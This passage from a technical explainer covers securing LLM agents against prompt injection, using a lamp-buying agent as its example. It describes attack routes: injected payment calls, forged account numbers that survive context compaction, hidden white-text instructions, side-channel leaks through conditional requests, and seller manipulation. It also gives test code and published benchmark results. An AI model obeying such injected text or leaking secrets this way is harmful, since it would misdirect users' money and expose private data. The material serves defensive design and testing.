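The delivery address passes this test because the reference agent also gives it to the shop, but a bank balance would fail because the reference agent never sends it to anyone.

By the theorem, an agent is secure in this sense if, at the first untrusted read, its monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof has two cases. Before that read, an injected call can't happen because the model has no injected instruction to follow. After it, the monitor silently refuses any injected call, so the attacker sees only what the reference agent would have done anyway.

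This holds however readily the model obeys, but it has several conditions:

- A trusted program carries out a plan that was complete before the agent read anything untrusted. If the model chooses each action as it goes, the theorem doesn't apply.
- Each injection causes a single tool call. An injection that can also overwrite the plan's stored values could put a secret into a message the plan sends later.
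- The moments at which the model obeys don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- Every call and every read passes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see refusals.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The theorem also compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between one read and the next.
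- The run eventually ends. For an agent that runs forever, Dongol adds the condition that the model doesn't keep obeying injections without end.

The theorem also covers only leaks. It doesn't show that an agent will avoid harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting a file.

Code has to remove tools such as email before the agent reads untrusted text. Removing them just before the agent looks up a secret is too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session, and an injection could make it send that data before the lookup.

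The lamp agent can't meet these conditions as it stands, since it has to fetch pages and pay after its first search. The developer can come closer to meeting them by splitting the task. In the first part, a model reads the search results and the shop's page but can't pay or send email. Code keeps only the order, stored as typed values. The user then approves the order, and code makes the payment without a model.

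Dongol's work also shows that the approval should specify the exact action. In one of his examples, a user approves a reply, but the monitor records only that the agent may send one message. An injected message then uses up the permission, and the monitor blocks the real reply. If the monitor records the exact message, an injected call can at most send that same message. For the lamp, the user should approve "£58 to this company" rather than "one payment".

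### Permissions don't belong in the conversation

It is unsafe to skip the `task` record and leave the £60 limit and the approved payee in the conversation for the model or another program to look up. Even if every model involved behaves sensibly, long conversations don't stay intact. When one nears the limit of the context window, many agents use compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier part and the agent continues from the summary.

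Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as a user message. A program that checks the latest user message to find out what the user wants would then read the summary instead, including anything the summary kept from web pages and emails.

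The researchers tested this with a version of Progent that writes new rules for each request. With the usual version, which writes rules once per session, the agent completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% with the new version. In one test, the user had named the account for a rent payment, and a notice from an attacker gave a different account as if it were ordinary information. After the conversation had been condensed into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did. Rules written from the user's own words never allowed that payment.

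Better summaries can't fully solve this. The strongest models usually marked injected commands as suspicious, but rarely did so with a false account number, which looks just like a real one. Fei and colleagues proved a limit on any system that sees only the text and not who wrote it. Let *p* be the chance that it accepts a value from a genuine record and *q* the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

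```
p − q ≤ d
```

where *d*, the total variation distance, measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of text apart. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are statistically identical. An attacker who imitates a genuine notice perfectly makes *d* equal 0, and the system then accepts the forgery as often as the real thing.

The researchers keep the user's words separate from the conversation. Code attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and preserves the message word for word. The agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the rules gets only the tagged messages. If any are missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 test runs with attacks, no attacker's action succeeded. Text that the user pastes in still counts as the user's own, so this doesn't solve the labelling problem described earlier.

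The lamp monitor can use a simpler mechanism because its permissions are a few values in a record. Even if the model summarises the conversation badly, `task.pence_left` stays the same.

### When untrusted text has to cause an action

Many useful tasks seem to require what these designs forbid. For example, a user may want an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area because nobody has worked out in general which such tasks can be made safe.

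Sometimes the developer can restrict an action so that it does little harm even if an attacker causes it. The calendar tool could create entries only in the user's own calendar, with no invitations to other people and no links. A malicious email could then add a false meeting, which is annoying but easy to delete.

Payments need stronger limits. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill their landlord emailed, the account number has to come from an email, but not from just any email. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate rule for each sensitive value in a tool call, such as a payee or a web address. Depending on the task, the value may come from the user's request, an authenticated source the user named, or the user's protected records. A model chooses the rules after reading only trusted information. Code then checks that the exact value appears in a text from an accepted source.

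Here the code would accept an account number from an email only if it has verified that the landlord sent it. On AgentDyn, a set of tasks that often depend on what the agent finds along the way, the test agent completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence, 36.7% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent. Attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence and 0.3% of the time with ROPE.

That is a much better compromise, but it works only if the source is trustworthy. If a criminal has taken over the landlord's email account, the false account number will pass. The lamp shop is a harder case, because the user has no reason to trust anything on its page.

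### Too many questions, and too many refusals

Most of these designs fall back on asking the user, and people who get too many questions stop reading them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that fixed rules can reduce the number of questions. Many current agents ask before every consequential action because they can't tell which ones are safe. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action breaks a rule. On AgentDojo, adding basic labels cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

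The paper's own agent, Prudentia, also takes the rules into account when it plans, so it can avoid actions that would need approval. It required up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, partly because it lets the user approve a piece of data once instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, for example, the user can mark the email as trusted instead of giving ten separate approvals.

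This saves time, but it is risky because the email could contain an eleventh job in white text that the user can't see. The user would approve the visible jobs, and the agent would treat the hidden job as trusted too. Approving data makes sense for short plain text that the code displays in full, but not for a web page. Approving each exact payment is slower but safer, and the lamp errand should need only one such approval.

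Fixed rules also stop some harmless tasks. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss at up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo, but they consider the usual comparison unfair because it compares a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that never has to ask permission. Many real products make the agent wait for permission before each payment or message. Under that requirement, the unprotected agent wouldn't complete those tasks alone either.

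The narrower the agent, the less usefulness it loses to these limits. The lamp monitor's rules block almost nothing that a shopper would want, while a general assistant would constantly run into similar rules. Willison quotes OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, who says that Lockdown Mode isn't for everyone but that the loss of functions is worthwhile for users at high risk.

### Leaks that the rules allow

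An agent can leak information about a secret even if a monitor blocks every message that contains it. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent may fetch only one approved address. An injected instruction can't put a secret into that address, but it can make the agent fetch the address only if the secret has a certain value. Someone who can see whether the request arrived learns one bit about the secret. This is a side channel, a way for information to escape through the agent's behaviour instead of the content of its messages.

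Refusals can do the same, as in the earlier CaMeL example, if an outsider can see them in an error message or a public log. Even approving exact messages can leak a little information. If an injected message happens to match the approved one, it goes out slightly early, and someone who can measure the timing learns that they matched.

Leaking one bit matters little if the secret is a home address, but it can matter if the secret is whether the user has a certain illness, or if the attacker can repeat the trick many times. The developer can limit the number of requests per task, hide refusals from outsiders, and start each task without private data from the last. The best protection is to keep the secret away from any model that reads untrusted text, since a secret the model never receives can't affect its behaviour.

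### Testing with a hostile stand-in

Developers often test an agent by showing it malicious pages and counting how often it misbehaves. This tests the model and the monitor together. If nothing goes wrong, the monitor may have worked, or the model may have ignored the page's instructions, which a later model might follow.

To test the monitor alone, the developer can replace the model with a short script that requests whatever an attacker would want. The developer doesn't need to write a malicious web page, because the script stands in for a model that has already been successfully attacked. Dongol's proofs use the same worst case, in which the attacker chooses how the model behaves.

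The test below tries every pair of payments from a list of edge-case amounts, to both the approved shop and an unapproved recipient. A fake bank records what it receives and rejects negative amounts, as a real bank would.

```
amounts = [-50000, 0, 1, 5800, 6000, 6001, 1000000]     # in pence
payees  = [SHOP, STRANGER]

def test_payments():
    for first in amounts:
        for second in amounts:
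            for p in payees:
                for q in payees:
                    bank = FakeBank()
                    stand_in = Script([pay(p, first), pay(q, second)])
                    run_agent(stand_in, bank)
                    assert bank.total_paid <= 6000
                    assert STRANGER not in bank.payees
```

This makes 7 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 196 runs, which take seconds because no model is involved. The test would have caught the bug in the earlier payment function, which accepted a negative amount and then overstated how much was left to spend. In the run that requests −£500 and then £60.01, the bank would receive more than £60 and the test would fail.

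Leaks need a different test, because no single message has to look wrong. Dongol notes that each of his proofs that an agent is insecure amounts to a concrete test, with two secrets, one attacker text and a visible difference. The developer can do the same by running the agent twice with different home addresses. This time the stand-in copies everything it can see into every value of every call:

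```
def test_leak():
    a = run_agent(Copier(), address="1 Elm Road")
    b = run_agent(Copier(), address="9 Oak Street")
    assert a.sent_to_anyone_but_shop == b.sent_to_anyone_but_shop
```

If the two records differ, some part of the address got out.

A monitor that refuses everything would pass all these tests, so the developer also needs a test in which an honest script buys the lamp for £58 and succeeds. If the developer deletes one of the four rules and no test fails, the tests don't cover that rule.

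The stand-in has to replace the model in the finished agent, with all the real tools connected to fake services. If the developer tests only the `allowed` function, they won't notice a tool that never calls it. Even tests of the whole agent cover only the requests that somebody thought to include. Short rules like these may also suit a solver like the one Progent uses, which can check all possible amounts at once.

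### What an outside test of Progent found

Few monitors have been tested against attackers who adapt to them, as Nasr and colleagues tested the twelve earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues began such testing in 2026 by repeating Progent's evaluation with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that also wrote the rules. They used banking, Slack and office tasks from AgentDojo and ran everything three times. Their adapted attack targeted the model that writes Progent's rules.

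| | No defence | Progent | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up well against the adapted attack, which did no better on average than the standard one. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers tested one small model and one type of adapted attack. They suspect their changes also made the attack less persuasive to the agent, so the low success rate may partly reflect a weak attack.

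In the office tasks, the model ignored the injected instructions even without a defence, so the zero attack success rates there aren't evidence that Progent blocks attacks. Replacing the model with a script that always made the harmful request would have tested Progent.

With these rules, the agent completed about two-fifths fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, mostly to write and update the rules. Shi and colleagues had found little loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, so a stronger model may write better rules. A monitor with rules written by hand, like the one for the lamp, needs no extra model calls.

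Progent's code refuses every call that the rules don't allow, so the attacks that still succeeded presumably used allowed calls. Narisetty and colleagues have not yet tested an attack designed to stay entirely within an agent's permissions. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't prevent one such attack, in which a seller tricks the agent into preferring its product over other valid ones. A stand-in for the lamp agent could do the equivalent by choosing the £49 copy and asking the user to approve its seller. If the user agreed, the payment would satisfy all four rules and every test above would pass.
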